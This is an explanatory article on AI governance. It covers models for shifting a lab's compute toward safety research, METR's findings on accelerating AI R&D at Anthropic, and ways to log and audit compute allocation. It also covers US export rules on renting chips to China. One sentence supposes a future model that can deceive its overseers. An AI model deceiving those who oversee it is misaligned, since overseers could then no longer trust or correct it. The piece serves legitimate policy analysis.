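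The budget changes the answer more gradually. Once it allows customers to lose about 30 per cent of their services, their share of compute can fall to 22 per cent. Capability research then becomes the better source of the next percentage point for safety, even if customers could later use every chip. A regulator who wants a small increase in safety compute might therefore take it all from customers, but should take a large increase from both customers and capability research.

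### Why Anthropic's spending changes the answer

Gan's answer also reverses when capability research uses more than 64 per cent of a lab's compute before any is moved to safety. The 63.5 per cent threshold is nearly the same number, but it is the share of compute customers would have after the takeoff period.

Anthropic spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on uses other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. If all of that went to capability research, moving one percentage point of the budget to safety would slow that research by about 0.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent at a lab that starts with 50 per cent of its budget there. Customers already have so little compute that losing more would hurt them badly. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, regardless of what customers could do with the chips later.

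But the 73 per cent includes free users, safety work and the use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff. Free access accounts for up to seven points. If safety research took about four points, as the figures for July suggest, at least 62 per cent was left for capability research and internal use. That could be above or below the flip point. Gan accepts that the true share might be below it, so Anthropic's accounts only weakly support his conclusion.

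Anthropic's behaviour provides a better argument for taking compute from capability research. The company told investors that it was "first and foremost a research lab", even though customers wanted more compute than it had. Gan infers that it values a chip in research above the revenue that chip would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk to everyone else would value capability research less than Anthropic does, and would take the compute from that research.

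### Why safety work should come early

In the main case, the timing of the lab's safety work matters more than whether the compute for it comes from customers or capability research. If the compute comes from customers and safety work gets a constant 14.8 per cent of the total, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57.7 per cent. If the lab does more of the work early, for the same total loss of service, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

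Under the early plan, safety research gets over a third of compute at first. Its share then falls in stages, reaching 5 per cent when capability is halfway to its endpoint. Safety knowledge lowers the risk in every month after the lab gains it, so it is most useful in the first month and protects almost nothing if gained in the last. Early safety work also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

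When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the same plan reduces it to 14 per cent. The plan removes about 49 per cent of the total hazard in both cases, although this improvement looks much smaller than the drop from 75 to 51. The chance of catastrophe doesn't fall in proportion to the hazard because a catastrophe can happen only once, so at high levels of risk much of the hazard is redundant.

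Gan's model favours early safety work partly because it assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute used for it rather than the number of chips. A lab learns as much from 10 per cent of a small fleet as from 10 per cent of a fleet eight times as large, so the same learning takes fewer chips early on, while the fleet is small. If learning depended partly on the number of chips, the case for starting early would be weaker, though knowledge gained early would still protect more of the future.

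The advice could reverse if useful safety research requires studying advanced models. Safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the period, which seems possible. A lab can't study how a model deceives its overseers until it has a model that can deceive them, and the AI agents that might do much of the research will also improve.

Gan also tests whether a regulator can fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of his 13 scenarios, a fixed rule does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, safety research also makes models more capable, and the fixed rule can leave the chance of catastrophe almost six percentage points higher than necessary, because the regulator could have given safety work a larger share without delaying research as much. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning whether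 safety projects advance capability than from learning exactly how productive they are.

All the results above assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If it continues, the constant plan that takes compute from customers still leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe in one of Gan's scenarios. The funding threshold hardly changes, so the comparison between the two sources still holds, but taking compute from either one does little to reduce the risk at this scale.

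### Whether less compute slows progress

Pacing by compute works only if capability research slows when it loses chips. In Gan's model, whether it does depends on $\varepsilon$. The table shows how much difference $\varepsilon$ makes for a lab that starts with half its compute in capability research.

| $\varepsilon$ | Pace after a cut from 50% to 20% | Research share needed to halve the pace | Funding threshold |
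|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 5% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 12.5% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 41.1% |

If $\varepsilon$ is low, a regulator has to take nearly all of a lab's research compute to slow its research much. If $\varepsilon$ is high, a moderate cut is enough, but each percentage point taken causes a longer delay, so it becomes better to take the compute for extra safety work from customers.

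The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

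METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and the figure was 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Most of the tests used tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

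Compute may still matter, because METR ruled out only an increase in the growth rate of training compute, and the compute itself was still growing. Suppose a lab's training compute triples every year, and its progress then doubles in speed. The tripling can't explain the doubling, because it was already happening before progress sped up, but progress might slow sharply if the tripling stopped.

METR also saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments, or of data or new ideas, would hold Anthropic back significantly within 12 months. But Anthropic's spending on compute had quadrupled in a year and it expected much more, so we can't infer from this what would happen if a regulator took away half the chips used for research. The AI systems that were speeding up the work also run on chips, so a large enough cut would reduce their help too.

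Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the details could help other labs go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

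Other evidence suggests that compute still limits research. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) pointed out that AI research depends on both labour and compute, so making researchers twice as fast doesn't double the speed of research. The note guessed that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive for that. If the exponents on labour and compute add up to one, the guess implies an exponent of about 0.55 for labour:

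$$3.5^{0.55} \approx 2$$

That leaves about 0.45 for compute, close to Gan's one half. This exponent is based only on a guess, but the guess was made for a different purpose and doesn't depend on Gan's assumptions.

The record of past progress is harder to interpret. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's later findings are evidence against this explanation for the whole year's progress, but not necessarily for one model's. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length had improved two to three times as fast as others. These reasoning models arrived at about the same time as heavier use of inference compute and reinforcement learning, so the separate effects are difficult to measure.

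Automation may also change $\varepsilon$. Today, a lab that loses 60 per cent of its research compute keeps all its human researchers, who can choose experiments more carefully or look for methods that need less compute. If AI agents did all the research, the same cut would remove 60 per cent of both the researchers and the experiments. Compute limits should therefore slow an automated lab more than one that relies on people. In Gan's model, once $\varepsilon$ passes 0.85, it is better to take compute for safety from customers than from research, even if customers could never use chips freed from research.

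Until then, good researchers can partly offset a compute limit by making each chip more productive, so IFP's proposal to move staff as well as chips makes sense.

### The case against pacing

The most common objection is that a lab that slows down will be overtaken. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. A law could answer the objection among American labs by binding them all equally, but it would not bind foreign labs. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up, and Gan's deadline is based on that estimate.

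Gan's equations suggest that the project's own limit might use up more than that year. If capability research fell from 50 per cent of compute to 5 per cent for the whole period, progress would slow to 32 per cent of its original pace and the lab would finish about 15 months late. The delay would be about ten months if safety research helps capabilities as much as the project assumes. Whether the lab can keep the limit and stay ahead of rivals could therefore depend on the size of that benefit, which nobody has measured. In the main case, the longest delay under Gan's plans is less than two months, well within the deadline, but his model doesn't include a rival that reacts.

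IFP would respond to foreign competition by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and by using talks with China to prepare common guidelines. A longer lead would give American labs more time to slow down safely, but it might also give China a reason to distrust the talks.

Another objection is that slower progress delays cures, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Moving compute to customers partly answers this, because more people could use existing models. IFP also suggests using the chips for applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But more access to today's models won't cure a disease if the cure depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. This shift is more attractive when customers are waiting for compute, as they were for much of 2026, than when the extra chips would sit idle.

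Some critics fear that a government with the power to limit research will misuse it, for example by favouring certain companies or keeping the limits after the danger has passed. IFP makes avoiding such misuse a test for any policy, along with not putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. It would start with measures that are useful even if the risks prove small, such as public reporting and more technical staff in government. It also warns that if the government does nothing, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

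A conditional plan like IFP's also needs people to agree that a lab has passed the threshold, which may be difficult. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much progress was accelerating.

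People who see only public models may reach yet another conclusion. IFP noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August, whereas METR could include unreleased Anthropic models. A threshold based on public test scores could therefore trigger months late. Using internal scores would make it trigger sooner, but only if outsiders could see them.

Finally, a lab can reverse a reallocation quickly. Chips that serve customers in March can return to research in April if the rule expires, and by then the lab will own more of them. Gan points out that a complete pause has a similar effect because compute builds up while research is stopped, and the lab then passes through the dangerous stages faster. That means fewer months of exposure, so in his model an early pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it. But the faster pace also leaves less time between models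 to notice a problem. A regulator could avoid a sudden surge by raising research's share of compute in steps, with each increase depending on safety findings.

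## Measuring and checking where compute went

A limit on capability research or a minimum for safety research is useful only if outsiders can tell whether the lab is keeping to it. Dean and Larsen therefore propose an accounting procedure along with their limit. The lab records what ran on its chips, works out how much compute went to each use and publishes the result, and an independent auditor checks it.

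### Logging workloads and converting chips

The lab starts with a database of its workloads, meaning all the jobs and services that run on its chips. Dean and Larsen want each entry to show the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. Inference entries also include the model and the number of tokens, while research entries include references to the code and datasets.

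AI agents make good records more important. A researcher might ask an agent to test an idea, and the agent might start 40 jobs overnight. Unless the log links those jobs to the agent, and the agent to whatever launched it, nobody will know a month later what the jobs were for.

Hours on different chips then need a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. Suppose safety researchers used 40,000 hours on H100s, and capability researchers used 40,000 hours on newer chips worth 2.5 H100s each. Safety had half of the chip-hours but only 29 per cent of the compute:

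$$\frac{40{,}000}{40{,}000 + (40{,}000 \times 2.5)} = \frac{40{,}000}{140{,}000} \approx 29\%$$

The ratio of 2.5 is the lab's choice, and other choices may be just as defensible. The newer chip might have 2.5 times the H100's peak speed but run a large model four times as fast because it has better memory. Safety's share is 20 per cent with a ratio of 4 and 33 per cent with a ratio of 2. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their ratios so that readers can see when a share has changed only because the ratio did. A lab that changes its ratios should also recalculate its earlier figures.

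### Sorting workloads and publishing the result

Next, the lab separates capability research from everything else. Dean and Larsen suggest that AI systems do some of the sorting and people do the rest.

Reviewers may have less to read than expected. On Meta's research clusters, fewer than a tenth of the jobs took over 90 per cent of the GPU time. The larger cluster ran about 7,200 jobs a day, so reviewers who checked only the biggest tenth would have about 10,000 jobs to look at every two weeks, many of them from the same projects. A frontier lab runs more jobs, but its compute is probably at least as concentrated in the largest ones.

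The lab also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare and broken machines and new racks that aren't running yet. A lab that has just received a large delivery will report a lower share for every use until the new chips are running, so a fall in the capability share doesn't always mean the lab is doing less capability research.

Dean and Larsen's example of a finished disclosure looks like this. They invented the numbers for illustration.

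| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, without later training on the traffic | 19% |
| Serving customers, with later training on the traffic | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen divide internal inference between the two kinds of research instead of giving it its own row. A coding agent's compute, for example, counts as capability research if the agent is helping to train a stronger model.

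Each report would also explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It should repeat the total next to every percentage, to prevent the kind of mistake Bloomberg made with Anthropic's figures.

### Work with more than one purpose

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) exclude some kinds of work from capability research but count doubtful cases, because they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They don't worry about activities that use very little compute. They point out that a lab could avoid every dispute about classification by counting all its work as capability research, but a limit on that total would also restrict safety research and service to customers, which they want to leave room for.

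Safety methods that also make models more useful are the most common doubtful case. Suppose researchers train a model to notice when it is unsure and check its answer. The model then misleads people less often but also gets better at long tasks. Dean and Larsen would count all of this compute as capability research, so a lab close to its limit might drop the method.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) discusses AI safety laws that apply above a certain development cost or amount of compute. It argues that the accounting should be hard to game but should not discourage companies from reducing risks. These aims conflict when deciding whether to exempt safety work, because a generous exemption protects useful methods but also gives labs a reason to stretch the word "safety".

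It would be better to give mixed work, which improves both safety and capability, its own row than to split its compute equally between the two. An equal split would reduce the conflict, but people would then argue over the split for every project. If a lab reported 4 per cent for work that only improves safety and 6 per cent for mixed work, readers would know that the safety share was between 4 and 10 per cent. A regulator could count the mixed row in whatever way the law required.

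Labs can repurpose evaluations after reporting them. Suppose a team uses 2,000 H100-hours to test whether a model can find security flaws in software, and three months later another team turns the tests into training exercises. The training counts as capability research and probably takes far more than 2,000 H100-hours, so it hardly matters how the lab classifies the original tests.

It matters more if the tests were large and the lab trains on their transcripts, because Dean and Larsen count generating training data as capability research. The log links training jobs to their datasets, so an auditor could trace the transcripts back to the tests, and the lab could correct its earlier report.

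When a lab trains on customers' conversations, the same hour on a chip both helps the customer and produces training data. For example, a programmer gets help with a bug in March, and in June the lab trains its next model on the exchange. Dean and Larsen count that hour as capability compute, even if the lab paraphrased the conversation before training on it. Although the customer would have received the same answer anyway, the exchange improves the next model, and without it the lab might have spent compute generating similar data itself.

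This rule also creates a timing problem. A report for two weeks in March can't include a decision the lab makes in June, so the lab would have to either revise old figures or count the conversations when it trains on them. Some customers' contracts also forbid the lab to keep their conversations, so the log contains no transcript for an auditor to compare with the training data.

### Who can check which part

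In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must confirm that the compute they can see went where the lab claims, and make sure there is no compute they can't see. Four kinds of outsider could help, each with access to different evidence.

| Who checks | Best evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Project plans, internal tools and conversations with staff | May not learn about compute missing from the lab's records |
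| Financial auditor | Contracts, invoices and payments | Can't easily judge what an experiment is for |
| Regulator | Any records the law allows it to demand, from every lab | Needs technical staff to interpret them |
| Cloud provider | Number of chips, hours, network traffic and power use | Sees only its own chips, and not the purpose of the work |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that a cloud provider can often tell training from inference without reading the customer's data, because the two differ in their network traffic and in how steadily the chips work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the broader point that compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because it requires physical chips that people can count.

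Some customers might rearrange their work to avoid a rule based on such patterns. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that providers could probably detect this.

Telling training from inference doesn't show whether compute went to safety or capability research, though. A safety researcher training a deliberately flawed model produces much the same network traffic as a capability researcher training a better one. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to tell from inference, because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which is inference.

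Cloud providers are therefore more useful for confirming how many chips a lab used. Even then, an auditor would need figures from every provider the lab uses. Anthropic has large contracts with at least seven suppliers. Several of them sell competing models, so Anthropic may not want them to study its workloads closely. Google DeepMind uses chips that its own parent company runs, so there may be no independent provider to ask.

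Financial auditors can help check a lab's total compute because somebody has to pay for every chip. If a lab's invoices cover 300 million H100-hours in a quarter and its log records 270 million, the auditor can ask about the other 30 million. Outside estimates are too rough to reveal a gap of that size. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 ran from 28 per cent below the median to 25 per cent above it.

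It also matters who pays the auditor. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the highest rating, the bank could go to another. AI labs could shop around for auditors in the same way. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor and sending the lab the bill.

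### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. That month, both companies also signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has done more to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

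METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower levels, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. At the top level, Anthropic can't block publication but can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

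These terms might still allow Anthropic to keep some compute figures secret. Its October announcement gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that it can't fully publish. Yet in September Anthropic said that evaluators would monitor measurements such as its compute allocation. METR could monitor these measurements without publishing everything it sees, for example by confirming that a published share is right to within a percentage point.

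METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows how such an arrangement can work, although it came from a separate project, as Sam McCandlish pointed out in a post quoted by ETV Bharat. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

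OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

Neither company appears to have published a compute split that an outsider has verified.

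### What the law requires

As passed in 2025, SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require labs to report how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs add their compute disclosure to this framework as a starting point. A lab that misrepresents how it follows its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A fine that size is a weak deterrent for a company like Anthropic, which spent $9.86 billion on compute in a single quarter.

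Dean and Larsen would prefer the figures to appear in financial disclosures, where false statements can lead to much more expensive lawsuits. Those disclosures don't normally include a safety share either. They group spending by its role in the business. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's compute, for example, appears under three headings: the cost of serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing.

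A company has to tell investors about things that would matter to their decisions. If a new law limited capability research, a lawyer could argue that a lab's compute split is one of those things, since the limit would affect the lab's future products. The argument is harder to make without such a law.

The government has not necessarily checked the figures in a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. The threat of a lawsuit works mainly by making executives careful. Dean and Larsen expect that if a chief executive and board could be liable for a false figure, they would order a thorough internal check before publishing.

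### How accurate the figures could be

Dean and Larsen think an auditor could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if the lab had strong reasons to mislead. This depends on auditing measures beyond their basic procedure, which they don't consider robust enough on its own to verify a slowdown. The 6 per cent figure is an estimate rather than the result of a trial, and they write that they aren't very confident in any given detail of their plan.

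An error of that size matters more for some rules than for others. Suppose the error is six percentage points of a lab's total compute. An auditor could easily confirm that capability research had fallen from 66 per cent to about 20. But if the law allowed only 5 per cent for capability research, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, a lab that seemed to comply might be using 11. The auditor also couldn't confirm that safety research had received the 4 per cent in the example disclosure, because the true figure might be close to zero. Enforcing a minimum for safety research would need a separate, more detailed check of the projects that count towards it.

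The two main weak points are compute left out of the count and work put under the wrong label. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because people tend to read a vague definition in their own favour when their team is close to its limit. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state explicitly that the lab has neither left out compute nor mislabelled work, so that somebody has to check before signing it.

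Random checks, such as the 30 or so project descriptions in each of Dean and Larsen's disclosures, can catch mislabelled work. Suppose 10 per cent of the compute that a lab labels as non-capability work really belongs under capability research. The chance that at least one of 30 independent draws lands on it is:

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

If only 2 per cent is mislabelled, the chance that a single draw includes any of it falls to 45 per cent. But with a new draw every two weeks, some would almost certainly appear within a year. The auditor still has to recognise mislabelled work when it is drawn, and a short description may not be enough, so the auditor should be able to read the code and question the researchers.

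An auditor who samples the log at random can't detect compute that was never logged. To find it, the auditor has to compare the log with chip purchases, cloud invoices and data centres' power use.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If a lab published its compute split every two weeks, competitors could infer from a jump in capability research's share that a large training run had begun. Publishing the figures three months late would make them less useful to competitors, and the auditor could still see them immediately.

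Labs have a weaker case for hiding the shares altogether. Anthropic has already published its safety share for one week in July and its spending on compute for half a year. Much of the commercially valuable information is in the project descriptions, which show what a lab is working on. An auditor needs these descriptions to tell safety research from capability research, so the lab has to reveal more to let the auditor check the shares more thoroughly.

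Governments faced a similar problem in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that the Soviets offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the inspectors might also be spies. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. A compute agreement could likewise cover only what is easy to verify, such as the total number of chips, and leave out how labs use them.

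Privacy is mainly a concern for customers' conversations. An auditor can use token counts to confirm how much compute went to customers without reading them. Checking whether the lab trained on a conversation is more intrusive, though the auditor could run a search program on the lab's machines and take away only the number of matches. The log also records what each employee runs, so the lab should stop managers from using it to monitor individuals.

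Keeping the log probably costs little compared with the compute it describes, because cluster schedulers already record who used which chips and for how long. Classification and auditing take more work, but the amount grows mainly with the number of large projects. If a review cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute by the third quarter of 2026.

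Cryptography could let a lab prove some facts without revealing its secrets, but it still takes a lot of computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves which model produced a reply. The proof is meant to keep the model's numbers hidden from whoever checks it. In tests on one of Meta's open models, the program needed about 72 times as much GPU time as producing the reply normally.

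A lab couldn't afford that for every request, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of serving customers:

$$\frac{72}{10{,}000} = 0.72\%$$

If the lab had used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. An evaluator could use this method to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. Each proof covers only the reply being checked and can't show what the lab's other chips were doing at the time. IFP wants the US government to fund research on verification and coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could try to solve this harder problem.

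## Government decisions on who may have compute

Labs and cloud companies choose among customers within limits that governments set. A government can forbid a sale, allocate compute it owns, or move its own orders to the front of the queue. The United States has the most power over AI chips, because American companies design most of them and US export law still applies after the chips leave the country.

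### Selling chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800\ \text{TPP}$$

BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory bandwidth is also below a set limit. The H200 qualifies because its peak speed is the same as the H100's. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so they don't qualify.

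The exporter must certify that it will ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, usually by sampling, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The January rule made it easier for a Chinese company to get H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia, because BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

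### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In 2023 BIS restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how South-East Asian countries then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. IFP estimated in October that remote access to overseas data centres would provide about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that capacity was in South-East Asia.

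BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the site will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will judge applications case by case.

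The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Clifford Kurz of S&P Global Ratings says this is equivalent to roughly one megawatt of power, so most data centres could exceed it. OpenAI had about 2,300 times that much compute at the end of 2025.

The threshold appears to depend on how many chips a customer can use, not how long it uses them. Renting 800 H100s for a day would require a licence, while renting 700 for a year would not. Those 700 chips would provide 6.1 million GPU-hours in that year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using only 2.8 million hours on similar chips to train its V3 model in 2024, not counting earlier experiments. A customer could therefore do a small, efficient training run without a licence, but a frontier run the size of GPT-4.5's would take 700 chips at least 14 years.

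A Chinese lab might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten operators. The rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, but unlinked sites appear to count separately. Chips spread across unlinked sites could still run experiments or serve customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, according to BIS, older restrictions already cover a site where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. Renting a whole small data centre therefore isn't a way around the limit.

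### What suppliers and data centres must check

A chip supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre's operator can't or won't provide this information, the law now presumes that the supplier knew about any prohibited use.

The data centre must also check who its customers are serving. A Singaporean company might rent 1,000 GPUs and use them to train a model for a company in Shanghai, or just to supply one. Either use can trigger the licence requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) suggests that operators may need to rewrite their contracts to find out who their customers are serving.

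The licence requirement also covers chips already installed. A data centre that bought GPUs for local customers needs a licence if it later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Applying by that date isn't enough, so an operator could lose its customers if BIS is slow to decide.

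Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also points out that the rule is unclear about whether chips rented to separate customers are counted together. Suppose a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each rental is below the threshold, but the two together exceed it. A cautious operator will probably drop one of the customers.

BIS exempts systems that recommend products, posts or videos, which it considers less dangerous. The operator must use the compute only for that purpose and file a report. A Chinese company could therefore lose the exemption by running a language model on its recommendation chips at night, the kind of sharing that makes a lab's fleet more productive.

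Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need US licences for advanced chips, regardless of whom they serve. Companies with US headquarters, such as Microsoft, can install the chips in those countries without a licence if their suppliers meet reporting requirements.

### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that providing computing power was a service its export rules did not cover. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS had thought it needed a new law. BIS now calls its interim final rule on remote access to GPUs an extension of existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*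 (2026) considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A court could eventually narrow the rule, but operators must decide by February whether to keep their Chinese customers.

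### Who gained and lost capacity

Lenders reacted within days. Four loans worth $7.8 billion to data centres serving Chinese companies faced delays or extra reviews, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. No cancellations were reported. If the loans fall through, the rule will reduce future supply as well as redirect existing chips.

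*B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that some Asian operators began looking for American customers. US startups and labs could gain these operators' capacity. The search for new customers may have added to the fall in rents that November, although some rents were already falling when the rule appeared.

Malaysia probably has the most to lose from US chip curbs. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand there to shift towards American cloud companies and away from operators with Chinese links.

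Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out. This leaves a large gap in a rule meant to limit their compute, though the US government can monitor and shut down a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Johor.

### The case for limits on China

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that democracies should lead in AI because the Chinese government would use the most capable models for repression, hacking and war. It also argues that a close race would push labs in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

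Anthropic considers compute the best place to apply pressure because China has talented researchers, data and cheap energy, but few advanced chips. It cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also argues that better algorithms can't replace the missing chips, because finding those algorithms takes many experiments.

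Six months before BIS acted, the paper called for closing the overseas rental route. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightens chip controls and cracks down on Chinese labs that train their models on the outputs of American models.

The November rule would probably provide only a small part of that lead. Suppose China lost all the compute it rents abroad, or 24 per cent of its total, and its capability research lost the same share. If the pace of research depends on the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, it would slow by about 13 per cent:

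$$\sqrt{0.76} \approx 0.87$$

Chinese labs would then fall about another month and a half behind each year. The effect could be larger if the rented chips are the only ones suitable for big training runs, or smaller if the labs find substitutes. Anthropic's longer estimate also depends on stopping smuggling and limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it competes with Chinese labs and could rent the chips they give up.

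### The case against them

Nvidia's main objection to export controls is that they give Huawei a protected market. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He argued that if Chinese developers write their software for Huawei chips, other countries may adopt those chips too.

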